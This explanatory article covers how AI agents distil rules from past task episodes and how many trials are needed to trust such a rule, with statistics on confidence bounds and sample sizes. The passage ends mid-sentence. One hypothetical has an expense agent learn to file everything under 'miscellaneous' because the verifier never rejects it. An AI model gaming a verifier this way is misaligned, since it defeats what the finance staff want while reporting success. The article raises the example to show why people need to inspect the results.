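# How many examples an AI agent needs before it can trust a pattern learned from task feedback

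## What does an agent learn from task feedback, and what would it mean to trust it?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks in several steps, such as fixing a bug, booking a flight or filling in a form, by acting on software or some other environment and reading the results. Many agents do the same kind of task repeatedly, and developers have given them ways to learn from it. When a task has gone well or badly, the agent writes down a lesson, which it is given again when a similar task comes up. Good lessons keep the agent from repeating mistakes, but if a lesson is wrong, the agent will regularly make a mistake it used to make only occasionally. Since an agent may write a lesson after seeing very few tasks, sometimes just one, it matters how many examples it should have before acting on that lesson.

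An episode is one attempt at one task, from the instruction to the outcome, and its trajectory is the record of what the agent saw and did. The outcome is the state in which the agent leaves its environment, which may differ from what the agent reports. Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an agent that ends a conversation by saying it has booked a flight. The outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Two episodes of the same task can end differently because a model's output varies from run to run. An agent may succeed at one task nine times in ten and at another only half the time, so a single success or failure is weak evidence of how often it succeeds at either.

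A verifier, which can be a program, a person or another model, judges the outcome of a task. Programs are fast and cheap, but they mark down good solutions that don't match the expected pattern. Models can judge open-ended work, but their verdicts vary, and people are slow and expensive. An agent learns about success and failure from these verdicts, so their faults affect what it learns. Anthropic describes one such fault in Terminal-Bench, a set of test tasks for coding agents. A task might ask for a script without naming a file path, while the tests checked for the script at one particular path. Any lesson an agent drew from failing for that reason would be about the test rather than about writing scripts.

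### Weights and memory

A lesson can go to one of two places. Developers can train the model further, which changes its weights, the many numbers that fix how it turns input into output. Or they can leave the weights alone and let the agent write to a memory: text outside the weights that the agent sees again in later episodes. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) puts the arrangement in a formula:

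y ~ f_θ( φ(o, s) ⊕ ψ(M; q) )

Here f_θ is the model with weights θ, and y is its output. The term φ(o, s) represents the agent's current observations and state. M is the memory, q is the query the agent uses to search it, and ψ retrieves the matching entries. The sign ⊕ joins those entries to φ(o, s), often by pasting them into the prompt. When the agent learns, it updates M and leaves θ unchanged.

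This difference matters for trust because a person can read an entry in a text memory, ask what evidence supports it, and delete it, whereas a change to the weights leaves no such entry to inspect. *Route to Remember* (2026) trained facts about a user into a model's weights and found that the model recalled recent facts well but lost older ones and could not detect when a fact had never been recorded. Its remedy was to check the model's answers against a text store. The paper studied facts about users, but lessons about tasks also need something to be checked against. The agents considered here have frozen weights and learn by writing to a text memory.

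*From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes a development from storing whole trajectories, to evaluating them, to distilling experience that carries over to unfamiliar tasks. This distilled experience takes the form of a rule, a reusable instruction that the agent, or another model working for it, draws from past episodes. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) illustrates how useful a rule can be. In one of its games, the agent has 30 actions and must find out what each new boss prefers. An agent running on the model Opus 5 had learned in earlier episodes which visible traits of a boss's desk went with which preferences, so it often picked a good action at once, and it scored 137. An agent running on Sonnet 5 tested actions afresh on every boss and scored 67. These are single episodes chosen as illustrations, and the models differ in more than their rules, so the gap doesn't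 measure how much rules help in general.

A rule also leaves out details of the experience it came from. In *Organizational Learning*, a review of how organisations learn, Levitt and March (1988) observed that an organisation's routines make "the lessons, but not the history" available to people who were not there. An agent that stores rules loses the history too, and this can lower its accuracy. In one comparison in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), an agent whose model kept rewriting its stored lessons reached 43.2% accuracy, against 76.6% for an agent that kept the raw trajectories.

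So a careful system records at least the support of each rule, which is the number of separate episodes that back it. Because support is a count and not a proportion, a rule with a support of 8 may have held in 8 episodes out of 8 or in 8 out of 40. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), which extracts rules from the logged behaviour of trained agents, reports support separately from the proportion, which it calls confidence. It also keeps both separate from coverage, so that readers don't mistake a precise but rare rule for a broadly applicable one.

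Trusting a learned claim can mean permitting it to guide a later prediction or plan, which doesn't require a feeling of certainty. *EvoBelief* (2026) calls this permission "authority". In its chemistry example, one batch of a compound decomposes at 90 °C, and the agent may suspect a rule about heating. The rule must hold again in a later episode, with a different batch, before it may guide any decision, because the event that suggested a rule can never authorise it alone. Promotion is the decision to let a candidate rule guide future episodes, so the number of examples an agent needs before it can trust a rule is the number needed for promotion.

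### An invented example

In a made-up example, a company uses an agent to file expense reports. For each task, the agent receives a receipt and a line of explanation, fills in a web form and submits it. The accounts software serves as the verifier and accepts or rejects the report. Over a long record, the agent has succeeded on 60% of tasks. After one rejection, it reads the trajectory, notices that it chose the expense category before uploading the receipt, and writes the rule "attach the receipt before choosing a category" into its memory. It succeeds on 8 of the next 10 tasks.

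With the rule in its memory, the agent succeeded on eight of those ten reports and failed on two. An agent with a 60% success rate would have got about six through anyway, so the evidence for the rule is only about two extra successes. Whether that is enough depends on what "reliable" means, and it could mean at least four things.

### Four meanings of "reliable"

They could mean that the pattern *recurs*. The agent saw one report fail after it chose the category first, and the claim is that other reports fail in the same way. *SynAct* (2026), a method in which an expert writes rules from an agent's failures, starts from the observation that a single decision can expose a mistake without revealing whether it recurs across tasks. The expert therefore looks at all the collected cases together and counts how many each type of failure explains. A count of examples is the right kind of evidence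 for this claim, provided the examples are separate, since ten reports for the same hotel stay are closer to one example than to ten.

They could mean that the rule is *true*, in that the order of the steps affects the outcome. More examples help much less to establish this. Perhaps the agent tends to attach the receipt first when a report has only one receipt, and such reports are easy. Attaching the receipt first would then go with success even over a thousand episodes, and the thousandth would be no better evidence of a cause than the tenth. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), which has a model infer how a software environment works from records of its use, instructs that model to treat a repeated correlation as tentative unless a contrast or an invariant supports causality. In the expense case, filing the same report in both orders would provide a contrast.

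The contrast also has to include failures. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* makes this point about companies. Only the survivors are still around to study, and among them a risky practice can appear to improve performance even when it has no relation to performance among all the firms that ever tried it. An agent that saves only its successful trajectories has a sample with the same bias.

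Somebody else may care only whether the rule *improves results on new tasks*. A true rule adds nothing if the agent would have attached the receipt first anyway, while a false one may help if reading any reminder about the form makes the agent check it more carefully. *AhaBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn over long periods, proposes a way to test whether the rule's content is what helps. The agent tries each new task with the extracted rule and with text of the same length that is unrelated, shuffled or wrong, while the agent, its tools, its action budget and the starting state stay fixed. If the wrong text helps as much as the rule does, the improvement can't be credited to the rule's content. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of new tasks in the comparison and hardly at all on the rule's support, since a rule with a support of 1 can pass such a test and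 one with a support of 50 can fail it.

The last meaning is that following the rule is *what people wanted*. The verifier stands in for their wishes and can get them wrong. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5, given a flight-booking problem in a benchmark of customer service tasks, found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result, but it failed the test as written. A verifier can just as easily pass work that people don't want. Suppose the expense agent discovers that the accounts software never rejects a report under "miscellaneous", and writes that down as a rule. The pattern recurs, the rule is true, and the success rate on new tasks goes up, but the finance department would strongly object to reports filed this way. More episodes with the same verifier cannot reveal the problem, because each one adds to the rule's support, so somebody has to look at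 the reports.

The number of examples a rule needs therefore depends on the claim being tested. To test the claim that the rule improves results, someone also has to choose a margin, meaning the smallest improvement worth detecting, and decide how often they are willing to be wrong. For the expense agent, a complete question might be how many new reports it would take to show that the rule lifts success from 60% to at least 70%, if the company accepts a one-in-twenty chance of promoting a useless rule and a one-in-five chance of passing over a good one. A different margin or tolerance gives a different number. Anthropic tells developers that 20 to 50 simple tasks are a great start for testing an agent, because early changes to a system tend to have large effects, which small samples can reveal. A mature agent needs more or harder tasks because the remaining effects are smaller. Eight successes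 out of ten would be weak evidence of an improvement over 60%, since an agent that had learned nothing would do at least that well about one time in six.

### Why small samples persuade

Most people would guess a figure lower than one in six, and training in statistics does little to prevent this error. In *Belief in the law of small numbers*, first published in 1971, Tversky and Kahneman (1982) asked psychologists at two professional meetings to suppose that an experiment on 20 subjects had confirmed their theory, with a result 2.23 standard errors from zero. The psychologists then estimated the probability that 10 more subjects, analyzed alone, would give a significant result on a one-tailed test. The median answer was 0.85.

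Suppose the first experiment measured the effect exactly right. With half as many subjects, the expected result shrinks by a factor of the square root of two, from 2.23 standard errors to about 1.58. That is just below the 1.645 needed for significance, so the chance of a significant result is a little under one half. The respondents had assumed that a small sample must resemble the population it came from, which is the mistaken belief the paper's title refers to.

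People misjudge both small and large samples, so telling them that large samples are better is not enough. In *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017) paid participants for accurate judgements about coin flips. Participants overestimated how likely a short run of flips was to be balanced between heads and tails, and underestimated how closely a large sample would keep to the expected share. Someone who makes both errors will promote a rule too early and then give too little weight to a few hundred episodes that contradict it.

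Organisations also have to learn from important events that rarely happen. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) asked how organisations interpret history from such events, and saw a tension between the need for members to agree on what an event meant and the need to get it right. Members can agree on an interpretation that is wrong. March and colleagues described how organisations can learn more from limited experience by examining a rare event in more detail or simulating events that did not occur. An agent can do both, by rereading a trajectory or practising on made-up tasks, but neither adds an independent observation of a real task.

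Agents seem most exposed to what Levitt and March call superstitious learning, in which the experience of learning is compelling but the supposed link between action and outcome is wrong. They expect it wherever results hardly depend on what anyone does. In very good times, only an exceptionally bad routine leads to failure, so whatever routine is in use appears to work. If the expense agent's success rate rose from 60% to 95%, almost any sentence in its memory would soon have a long record of successes.

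An agent's rules, though, come from a language model, which might be better at statistics than a psychologist. The evidence so far is discouraging, with some reservations. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of nine models, the newest of them GPT-5.2, on tasks that were each also given to 100 people. In one task, the subject reads 26 statements about members of one animal community and 13 about members of another, then picks a teammate. The proportion of favourable statements is the same for both, at 18 of 26 and 9 of 13. People chose the less-described community 46% of the time, and the models chose it 15% of the time on average. In a similar choice between two companies the gap was smaller, with 40% for people and 31% for the models. Most of the preference disappeared when the numbers of statements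 were equal, so the models were responding to volume. That is not clearly irrational, because a longer record of the same quality leaves less doubt. When Mai and colleagues gave the less-described side a slightly better record, the four models they retested still leaned towards the longer record in seven of eight settings, but the difference in quality was only about three percentage points.

Another of their tasks is closer to what an agent does when it looks for a cause in a trajectory. People and models read ambiguous stories, including one about a surge of emails and a promotion decision, and rated how strongly the events were connected from 1 to 7, where 4 meant uncertain. People averaged 4.34 and the models 5.37. In a version where the order of events was evidence against a connection, the ratings of the four retested models fell to about 2.6. The models could use evidence against a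 pattern when they were given it, but an agent that writes its rule after a single failed expense report has no such evidence.

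## How do agents turn past tasks into rules?

IBM has a real assistant similar to the invented expense agent. It runs on watsonx Orchestrate, the company's platform for automating business tasks. The assistant received an expense claim with a receipt in HEIC, an unsupported image format. It tried to submit the claim before converting the file, and called the submission tool twice. A model used the record of those steps to derive the rule that unsupported receipts need converting first. When another employee later sent a TIFF receipt, the assistant retrieved the rule, converted the file to PDF and submitted the claim once.

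*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes altk-evolve, an open-source library that turns an agent's past tasks into rules. The paper uses the expense claim only as an illustration. Its measurements come from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes Python code to operate nine simulated applications, including email, payments and shopping, and a program checks the result of each task. The agent first practises on one set of tasks. The library extracts rules from this practice, merges duplicates, stores the resulting rules and gives some or all of them to the agent, which then attempts 168 other tasks.

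### Extraction

Altk-evolve keeps every practice trajectory, whether the agent succeeded or failed. A language model reads each one and writes one to three rules, which are short instructions about what to do differently next time. The benchmark's result, not the model's opinion, determines whether a rule counts as evidence from a success or from a failure. With DeepSeek-V3.2, 147 trajectories yielded 290 raw rules, 228 from successes and 62 from failures. The same model ran the agent, wrote the rules and later merged them, because IBM wanted an agent that could learn from its own logs without a stronger model or a person to teach it.

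The hard part is working out which decision caused a success or failure. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier IBM system on which altk-evolve builds. An agent that fails at step 15 may have made the mistake at step 3, so the system has a model trace each failure from its immediate cause back to its root cause. The system also looks for faults in successful runs. For example, if an agent empties a shopping cart one item at a time when a single command would have been enough, the system can make a rule to use that command. It can also split a trajectory into subtasks, such as logging in or fetching data, so that a rule about logging in can apply to otherwise unrelated tasks.

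A rule also needs a scope, the conditions under which it should apply. *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Allard, Teinturier and colleagues, 2026) gives every rule a trigger and an action. One rule came from an agent that tried to email people by name and got an error. The trigger is having to send an email when the agent has only names, and the action is to look up the addresses in the contacts first. The prompt for the model that writes the rules gives "I should be more careful with files" as an example of a bad rule. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) states more generally that a rule can drop the names and incidental details of an episode but has to keep the conditions that made the episode evidence for the rule. If the IBM assistant had stored "convert every receipt to PDF", it would have lost the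 condition that the original format was unsupported.

At this stage a raw rule is a model's reading of one trajectory. Nothing has tested whether the step it blames made the difference.

### Merging, and why the count must survive it

Raw rules accumulate quickly, and many repeat each other. For example, AppWorld's applications return long lists one page at a time. If the agent learns from five tasks to request the remaining pages, its memory will hold five versions of the same advice. An agent that retrieves the ten most relevant rules may then get all five and miss another rule it needed. Altk-evolve therefore groups related rules by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. A model then merges rules in a group only if following one would amount to following the other. Each merged rule records its support, and any raw rule the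 model overlooks is kept unchanged.

Merging reduced the 290 raw rules to 191. Of these, 144 had a support of 1, meaning that each came from a single raw rule. The other 47 combined the remaining 146 raw rules, about three each. The library checks that the support figures still add up to 290 after the merge.

Without such a check, an agent can keep a rule but lose the evidence for it. Suppose eight separate reports lead the expense agent to write "attach the receipt before choosing a category". After merging, its memory holds one sentence, the same one a single report could have produced. If the merge also drops the number of reports, the agent can't later tell how much support the rule had, so it can't apply a minimum threshold.

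Jayaram and colleagues found two bugs in their merging code. An early version rebuilt each rule's record from a fixed list of fields that left out the support count. Another version inflated the support by counting a raw rule twice whenever the model repeated it within a merge. An automated code reviewer noticed this before any person did. Neither bug would have been visible in the wording of the rules.

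Even an accurate support count can mislead. Altk-evolve counts raw rules, and one episode can produce up to three, so a merged rule could have a support of 2 from two similar rules learned in the same episode. A rule can also have high support and still be wrong, as one of IBM's was, because support measures only how often the agent arrived at it.

### Storage and delivery

The library stores each rule with its trigger, its rationale, its support and the task it came from. Fang and colleagues argue for linking each rule to its source trajectory so that developers can find out why the agent has the rule and check whether the failures it should prevent still occur. Altk-evolve can add every rule to the agent's instructions or select some for each task. When it selects, it always includes the rules with the most support and adds others whose source tasks resemble the current one. Unselected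 rules stay in the library.

The best number of rules to give an agent depends on the model. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 79.8% of the test tasks without memory and 89.3% with all 191 rules. The weaker gpt-oss-120b rose from 39.9% to 51.2% with all 199 rules from its own practice, but it reached 55.4% with a selection of about 29. The difference between the full set and the selection is only seven tasks, and Jayaram and colleagues treat differences under about five as noise. They also compared the selections on the test tasks themselves, which biases the best one's score upward. The agent rereads its rules at every step, so the full set increased the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) DeepSeek used per task by 78%.

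### From retries to playbooks

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) was an early method for learning from written feedback. Its agent wrote a short reflection after a failed attempt and read it before trying the same task again. The memory usually held no more than three reflections. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of attempts. The number of examples behind a reflection hardly mattered, because the reflection only had to help with the task that produced it, and the agent tested it on the next attempt.

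Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) designed *ExpeL* to learn rules that would carry over to new tasks. They used Reflexion to collect failed and successful attempts, then showed a model either a failure and a success at the same task or a batch of successes at different tasks. Pairing a failure with a success provides a contrast that a single attempt lacks. The model kept a list of rules and could add, edit, upvote or downvote a rule. Each new rule started with an importance count of 2. An upvote or edit raised the count by one, a downvote lowered it by one, and ExpeL deleted any rule whose count reached zero.

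The model upvotes a rule when it judges the rule relevant, so this count doesn't measure how much support the rule has. ExpeL also instructs the model to downvote rules that duplicate or contradict another. A rule learned from many episodes could therefore lose votes because the model wrote it down twice, whereas Altk-evolve would add the two copies' counts together.

As agents' memories grew, rewriting them could erase what the agents had learned. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run on AppWorld in which a model rewrote the agent's whole memory after each step. At one point the memory held 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no memory. The paper's method, usually called ACE, keeps a list of separate entries. A model proposes small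 additions and ordinary code merges them into the list, so no single rewrite can wipe it out.

Each ACE entry also has two counters, which record how often the agent has marked it helpful and how often harmful. Unlike support, these counts come from tasks the agent attempts after it has the rule. They are only as reliable as the agent's marking, though, and a helpful mark does not show that the agent would have failed without the rule.

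### Counting failures before writing the rule

Altk-evolve, ExpeL and ACE all write first and count afterwards. *SynAct* collects the cases first. The agent attempts each training task eight times, and SynAct looks for points where several runs were in the same situation but chose different actions. It scores each point by how much the choice reveals about where the run ended:

I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A)

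Here A is the action, O is the final outcome, and H measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose eight runs of a crafting game reach the same point, where four gather ingredients and four start crafting immediately. If all the gatherers finish in one state and all the crafters in another, the action determines the outcome and the score is 1 bit. If all eight finish in the same state, the score is 0. The score can be above 0 even if every run fails, because runs can fail in different ways.

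SynAct considers only actions that appear in at least two of the eight runs. An action with a 50% chance of appearing in each run passes this filter with probability 0.965, but one with a 10% chance passes with probability 0.187, so the method will usually miss rare mistakes.

In a worked example from the crafting game TextCraft, 50 training tasks produced 49 decision points, 20 of them from tasks that the agent had failed on every run. Claude Opus 4.6, standing in for the human expert, received all 49 in one request. It counted the cases of each kind of failure, identified which kinds a fixed instruction could correct, and wrote one four-line rule. Under this rule, the agent should check that it has every ingredient before crafting, calculate the total raw materials needed at the start, stop repeating a command that isn't working, and make intermediate items before the final one. The rule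 includes no items from the training tasks, and it raised accuracy by 14.2 percentage points.

SynAct's average gain after one round was 8.3 points across four benchmarks and four agent models. The scoring formula seems to contribute little, since choosing decision points at random gave about the same improvement after one round. Part of the gain comes from how the agent uses the rule. It first tries each task without the rule, and receives the rule only if it fails and a check finds the kind of mistake the rule addresses. Rules from ACE, used in the same way, produced roughly half of SynAct's gain. All these figures depend on a verifier reporting the failure and the agent being allowed to try again, which is reasonable to assume for a crafting game but much less so for a payment.

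### Do rules beat the raw record?

Rules may lose detail, but Allard and colleagues found that they helped an agent more than its raw trajectories did. They tested this on Gaia2, a benchmark that simulates a phone with 12 applications. Their agent learned from 244 tasks and then faced 76 new ones, with the same applications but different contacts, files and calendar entries. Each trajectory produced one rule, which was never merged or rewritten. The agent's success rate was 48.3% without memory, 46.4% with raw trajectories and 56.1% with 20 rules selected for each task. ExpeL reached 50.9%. Rules also beat trajectories when both took up the same amount of text, so compactness alone doesn't explain the result.

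When Allard and colleagues picked rules at random, performance peaked at 40 to 60 rules and then declined. Having GPT-5.2 choose 20 relevant rules worked better, though part of the advantage may have come from using a stronger model than the agent's own GPT-5-mini. With rules from failures alone, the agent scored 58.9%, against 49.9% with rules from successes alone, but the whole difference came from 28 search tasks. The accuracy of the feedback also mattered. When the agent had to judge its own success, it was right 70% of the time, and the rules it learned brought its success rate to only 51.2%.

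Rules also seem to transfer better than trajectories between different kinds of tasks. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent memories only from benchmarks other than the one it was being tested on. Across six benchmarks, the share of tasks it solved in at least one of three tries averaged 52.3% without memory, 53.4% with trajectories and 56.0% with general rules. On Terminal-Bench, trajectories lowered the share from 31.5% to 27.0%. Memory helped more as the pool of past experience grew.

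Other results favour raw trajectories, the full records of past tasks. In 2023 Zhao and colleagues found that retrieved trajectories helped more than rules on household chores (55% success against 50%), while rules helped more on questions that required searching Wikipedia (36% against 31%). Using both was best in each case. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* reports that an agent in an online-shopping simulation solved 64% of tasks with a memory distilled from 8 examples, but 20% with one distilled from 128, which was no better than having no memory. Performance with raw trajectories held up as their number grew.

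The same paper suggests that repeated rewriting is the cause. On 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could already solve, distilling all the solutions in one pass left its accuracy at 100%. Updating the memory after each puzzle lowered accuracy to 52.6% by the tenth round, although the solutions were the same. Each rewrite started from the previous one and could add to its errors. The decline also occurred with a stronger model. An agent running on GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory. When it had full control over its own memory, its score peaked at 80% and then fell to 68% after 400 steps.

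So the findings conflict less than they first appear to. Allard and colleagues wrote each rule once, without revising it, and tested it on tasks whose details had changed, so trajectories full of old names and files were little help. Repeated rewriting does the most visible damage, and when an agent keeps rewriting its rules, more episodes can make its memory worse. An agent that keeps its trajectories can at least rewrite its rules from the original evidence.

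### Training experience into the weights

An agent can also do without the memory once it has learned from it. Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, let an agent attempt the same task several times with its earlier attempts in view, and then trained the benefit into the model's weights. One copy of the model, the teacher, can still see the record of those attempts. It goes back to each recorded situation and proposes the next action. Another copy, the student, sees the situation without the record of experience and learns to propose the same action, by minimising

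L(θ) = − Σ_t log π_θ(a′_t | h_t)

where h_t is the history up to step t, a′_t is the teacher's action, and π_θ(a′_t | h_t) is the probability that the student, with weights θ, gives to that action. Nobody carries out the teacher's actions in the environment, so this stage needs no new episodes.

The original model solved 5.3% of 749 software tasks. It solved 76.4% with its experience in view and, after training, 51.4% without it. This training therefore preserved 64.8% of the gain (46.1 of 71.1 percentage points). On six text-adventure games, it preserved 93.4%. Training the model directly on the recorded trajectories preserved only 3.8% of the gain on the software tasks. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights according to rewards, reached 17.7% on those tasks with 9.6 times as many episodes.

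These scores come from tasks the model had practised. On 494 software tasks it had not seen, its success rate rose from 4.62% to 8.84%. The model therefore learned something general, but most of the gain seems tied to the practised tasks.

Trusting such a model differs from trusting a rule because the weights hold no separate entry that developers could read or delete. Suppose the expense agent had learned to file reports under "miscellaneous" in this way. The developers could return to an earlier version of the model, which would also undo everything else it learned in that round, or repeat the training without the episodes that taught the habit, if they could still identify them. Because they cannot keep one habit and reject another, they have to accept or reject the whole round of training based on how the new model performs on held-out tasks, which were not used to train the model or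 choose between versions.

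## How many trials show that one rule works?

Suppose the company with the expense agent wants to test one rule, "attach the receipt before choosing a category". It fixes the wording, decides in advance how many reports to try, and uses only new reports, so the rejection that suggested the rule doesn't count as evidence for it. Without these precautions, the calculations below would be too optimistic. The highest-scoring of many candidate rules may have scored well by luck, and a company that checks after every report and stops when the results look good will promote useless rules more often.

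Without the rule, the agent succeeds on 60% of reports. If the rule is useless, the chance of exactly k successes in ten reports is

P(k) = C(10, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(10−k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick which k reports succeed. This gives 12.1% for eight successes, 4.0% for nine and 0.6% for ten. Together these make 16.7%, the one-in-six chance mentioned earlier.

A company that accepts at most a 5% chance of promoting a useless rule would have to require at least nine successes in ten trials, which a useless rule reaches 4.6% of the time. But a good rule that raised the success rate to 80% would meet that requirement only 38% of the time, so the company would usually reject it too.

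A larger test can keep both errors low. If the company accepts a one-in-twenty chance of promoting a useless rule and a one-in-five chance of missing a good one, it needs about 33 reports to detect a rise from 60% to 80%. It needs about 140 to detect a rise from 60% to 70%.

### What a good record rules out

The company can also use the agent's record to calculate a 95% lower confidence bound, which estimates how low the agent's true success rate could plausibly be. Over many uses, this method should put the bound above the true rate no more than about 5% of the time.

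The usual textbook confidence interval is the observed success rate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, √(p̂(1−p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate and n the number of episodes. After three successes in three episodes, the standard error is zero, so the interval contains only 100%, as if the agent were certain to succeed every time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the method on simulated data with known success rates. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

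They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, as Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, had done for small samples in general. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, part of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the Wilson formula. Its lower bound is

L = [p̂ + z²/2n − z√(p̂(1−p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound. For eight successes in ten, L is 54%, so the record is still compatible with the agent's old rate of 60%.

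There is a simpler exact bound for a clean record, meaning one with no failures. An agent with success rate p succeeds n times in a row with probability p^n. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives the bound that Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial*, derives:

L = 0.05^(1/n)

| Successes without a failure | Exact lower bound | Wilson lower bound |
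|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 53% |
| 5 | 55% | 65% |
| 10 | 74% | 79% |
| 20 | 86% | 88% |

The two columns differ most for the shortest records, where the Wilson bound is too high. An agent with a true success rate of 53% would succeed three times in a row about one time in seven, not the one in twenty that the bound implies. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson because the exact method usually gives wider intervals than necessary, while Scholz prefers the exact method because these bounds are often used for accidents and defects, where extra caution is welcome. The exact bound is the safer choice for a rule with a short record and no failures.

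The methods can also lead to different decisions. In NIST's example, 4 of 20 sampled items are defective, and the exact 90% interval for the defect rate runs from 7.1% to 40.1%. If the expense agent succeeded on 16 of 20 reports, its exact 95% lower bound would therefore be 59.9%, just below the old rate, while the Wilson bound would be 62%, above it. If the decision depends on which formula the company chose, the company needs more reports.

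Solving the exact formula for n gives the number of successes in a row needed to support a given claim. At 95% confidence, an agent needs 29 to show that a rule is at least 90% reliable, 59 to show 95% and 299 to show 99%. A shortcut, the rule of three, gives almost the same answers. After n successes and no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, so showing a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

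Nuclear engineers use the same arithmetic when they test safety with computer simulations. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), of Idaho National Laboratory, describe a common method that needs as few as 59 simulation runs. With 95% confidence, the most extreme result in those runs is at least as extreme as 95% of all possible results. Using the second most extreme result instead requires 93 runs, and using the third requires 124. Likewise, to claim with 95% confidence that a rule works at least 95% of the time, an agent needs 93 episodes if the rule has failed once and 124 if it has failed twice.

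An agent that succeeds 99% of the time has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 episodes without a failure. If the company planned on 59 episodes and sees one failure, it can't keep running more until the numbers look right, unless its original plan allowed for that.

A bound on reliability also isn't evidence that the rule caused the success. For the expense agent, six successes in a row put the exact lower bound above 60%. But if the agent already succeeded on 95% of reports without the rule, it would need 59 successes in a row to show any improvement.

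### Comparing two versions

So far the company has compared new reports with an old success rate, but the new reports might be easier. The company can avoid this problem by running the agent with and without the rule during the same period and assigning reports to the two versions at random. Both success rates are then uncertain, so the test needs more episodes.

*Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes in medical research, gives an approximate formula for the number of episodes in each group:

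n = [z₁√(2p̄(1−p̄)) + z₂√(p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂))]² / (p₁−p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. The test is two-sided, so it can detect harm as well as improvement. With z₁ = 1.960, it has a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists. With z₂ = 0.842, it has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the stated size.

Distinguishing 60% from 80% takes about 82 episodes with each version, or 164 in all. Distinguishing 60% from 70% takes 356 each, and 60% from 65% takes about 1,470 each. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number because the formula divides by the square of the difference. A company that wants to detect a five-point improvement therefore needs almost 3,000 expense reports to test one rule.

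The number of trials needed also depends on the starting rate, because outcomes vary less from case to case when nearly all of them are the same. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* applies the same formula to repeat surgery after two treatments for broken ankles. Distinguishing a rate of 5% from 10% takes 433 patients per group, compared with 1,470 for distinguishing 60% from 65%.

The company can reduce the number by running both versions on the same reports. In practice, it would need a test copy of the accounts software, since it can't submit an employee's claim twice. Some reports are hard for either version, perhaps because the receipt is blurred, and others are easy for both. With separate groups, one version might get more of the easy reports by luck. With the same reports, that can't happen. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, expresses the benefit in terms of variance:

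Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

A and B are the two versions' scores on a task. Their covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the versions tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. The larger the covariance, the fewer tasks the comparison needs.

Suppose the rule raises success from 60% to 65%, and the two versions get different results on 20% of reports. Only the version with the rule succeeds on 12.5% of reports, and only the version without it succeeds on 7.5%. The paired test then needs about 630 reports, each run with both versions, for a total of roughly 1,250 episodes, compared with 2,940 without pairing. If the versions' results were unrelated, they would differ on 47% of reports, and pairing would not reduce the number of episodes.

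### What the company believed before the test

Unlike these calculations, a Bayesian calculation uses what the company knew about the rule before the test. It starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible success rates, and updates it with the test results.

Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before any trials. After s successes and f failures, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + s, 1 + f). Eight successes in ten trials give an 88% probability that the success rate with the rule is above 60%.

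That sounds more encouraging than the earlier result, but a uniform prior is a strange assumption here. Under that prior, the rule is as likely to bring the agent's success rate to 5% as to 60% or 95%, although a sentence about the order of two steps will probably change little. A company could instead start with a prior equivalent to 20 earlier reports at the old rate, 12 of them successful. The same ten reports would then give a 79% probability.

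The effect of the prior is easier to see if we assume the rule is either useless, leaving the success rate at 60%, or good, raising it to 80%. Each success multiplies the odds that the rule is good by 0.8/0.6, or 4/3, and each failure multiplies them by 0.2/0.4, or 1/2. Eight successes and two failures together multiply the odds by about 2.5. If the company initially thought the rule was equally likely to be good or useless, it should now think there is a 71% chance that the rule is good. If only one in ten of its earlier rules had been good, and it used that record as its prior, the probability would be 22%.

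If the agent kept succeeding on eight reports in ten, the company would need about 32 reports to reach 95% from the even prior and about 56 from the sceptical one. A full calculation would also include the possibilities that the rule does harm or helps only a little. Still, the example shows why two careful people can disagree about promotion after seeing the same test. The disagreement matters less as evidence accumulates. After three clean episodes, the uniform prior gives a 95% lower bound of 47%, against 37% from the exact method. After 20, the figures are 87% and 86%.

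### When episodes resemble each other

The formulas assume that episodes are independent. But five expense reports from the same conference may have the same currency and kind of receipt, so an agent that can handle one can probably handle the rest.

The design effect measures how much this costs. For n episodes in equal groups of m, the effective sample size is

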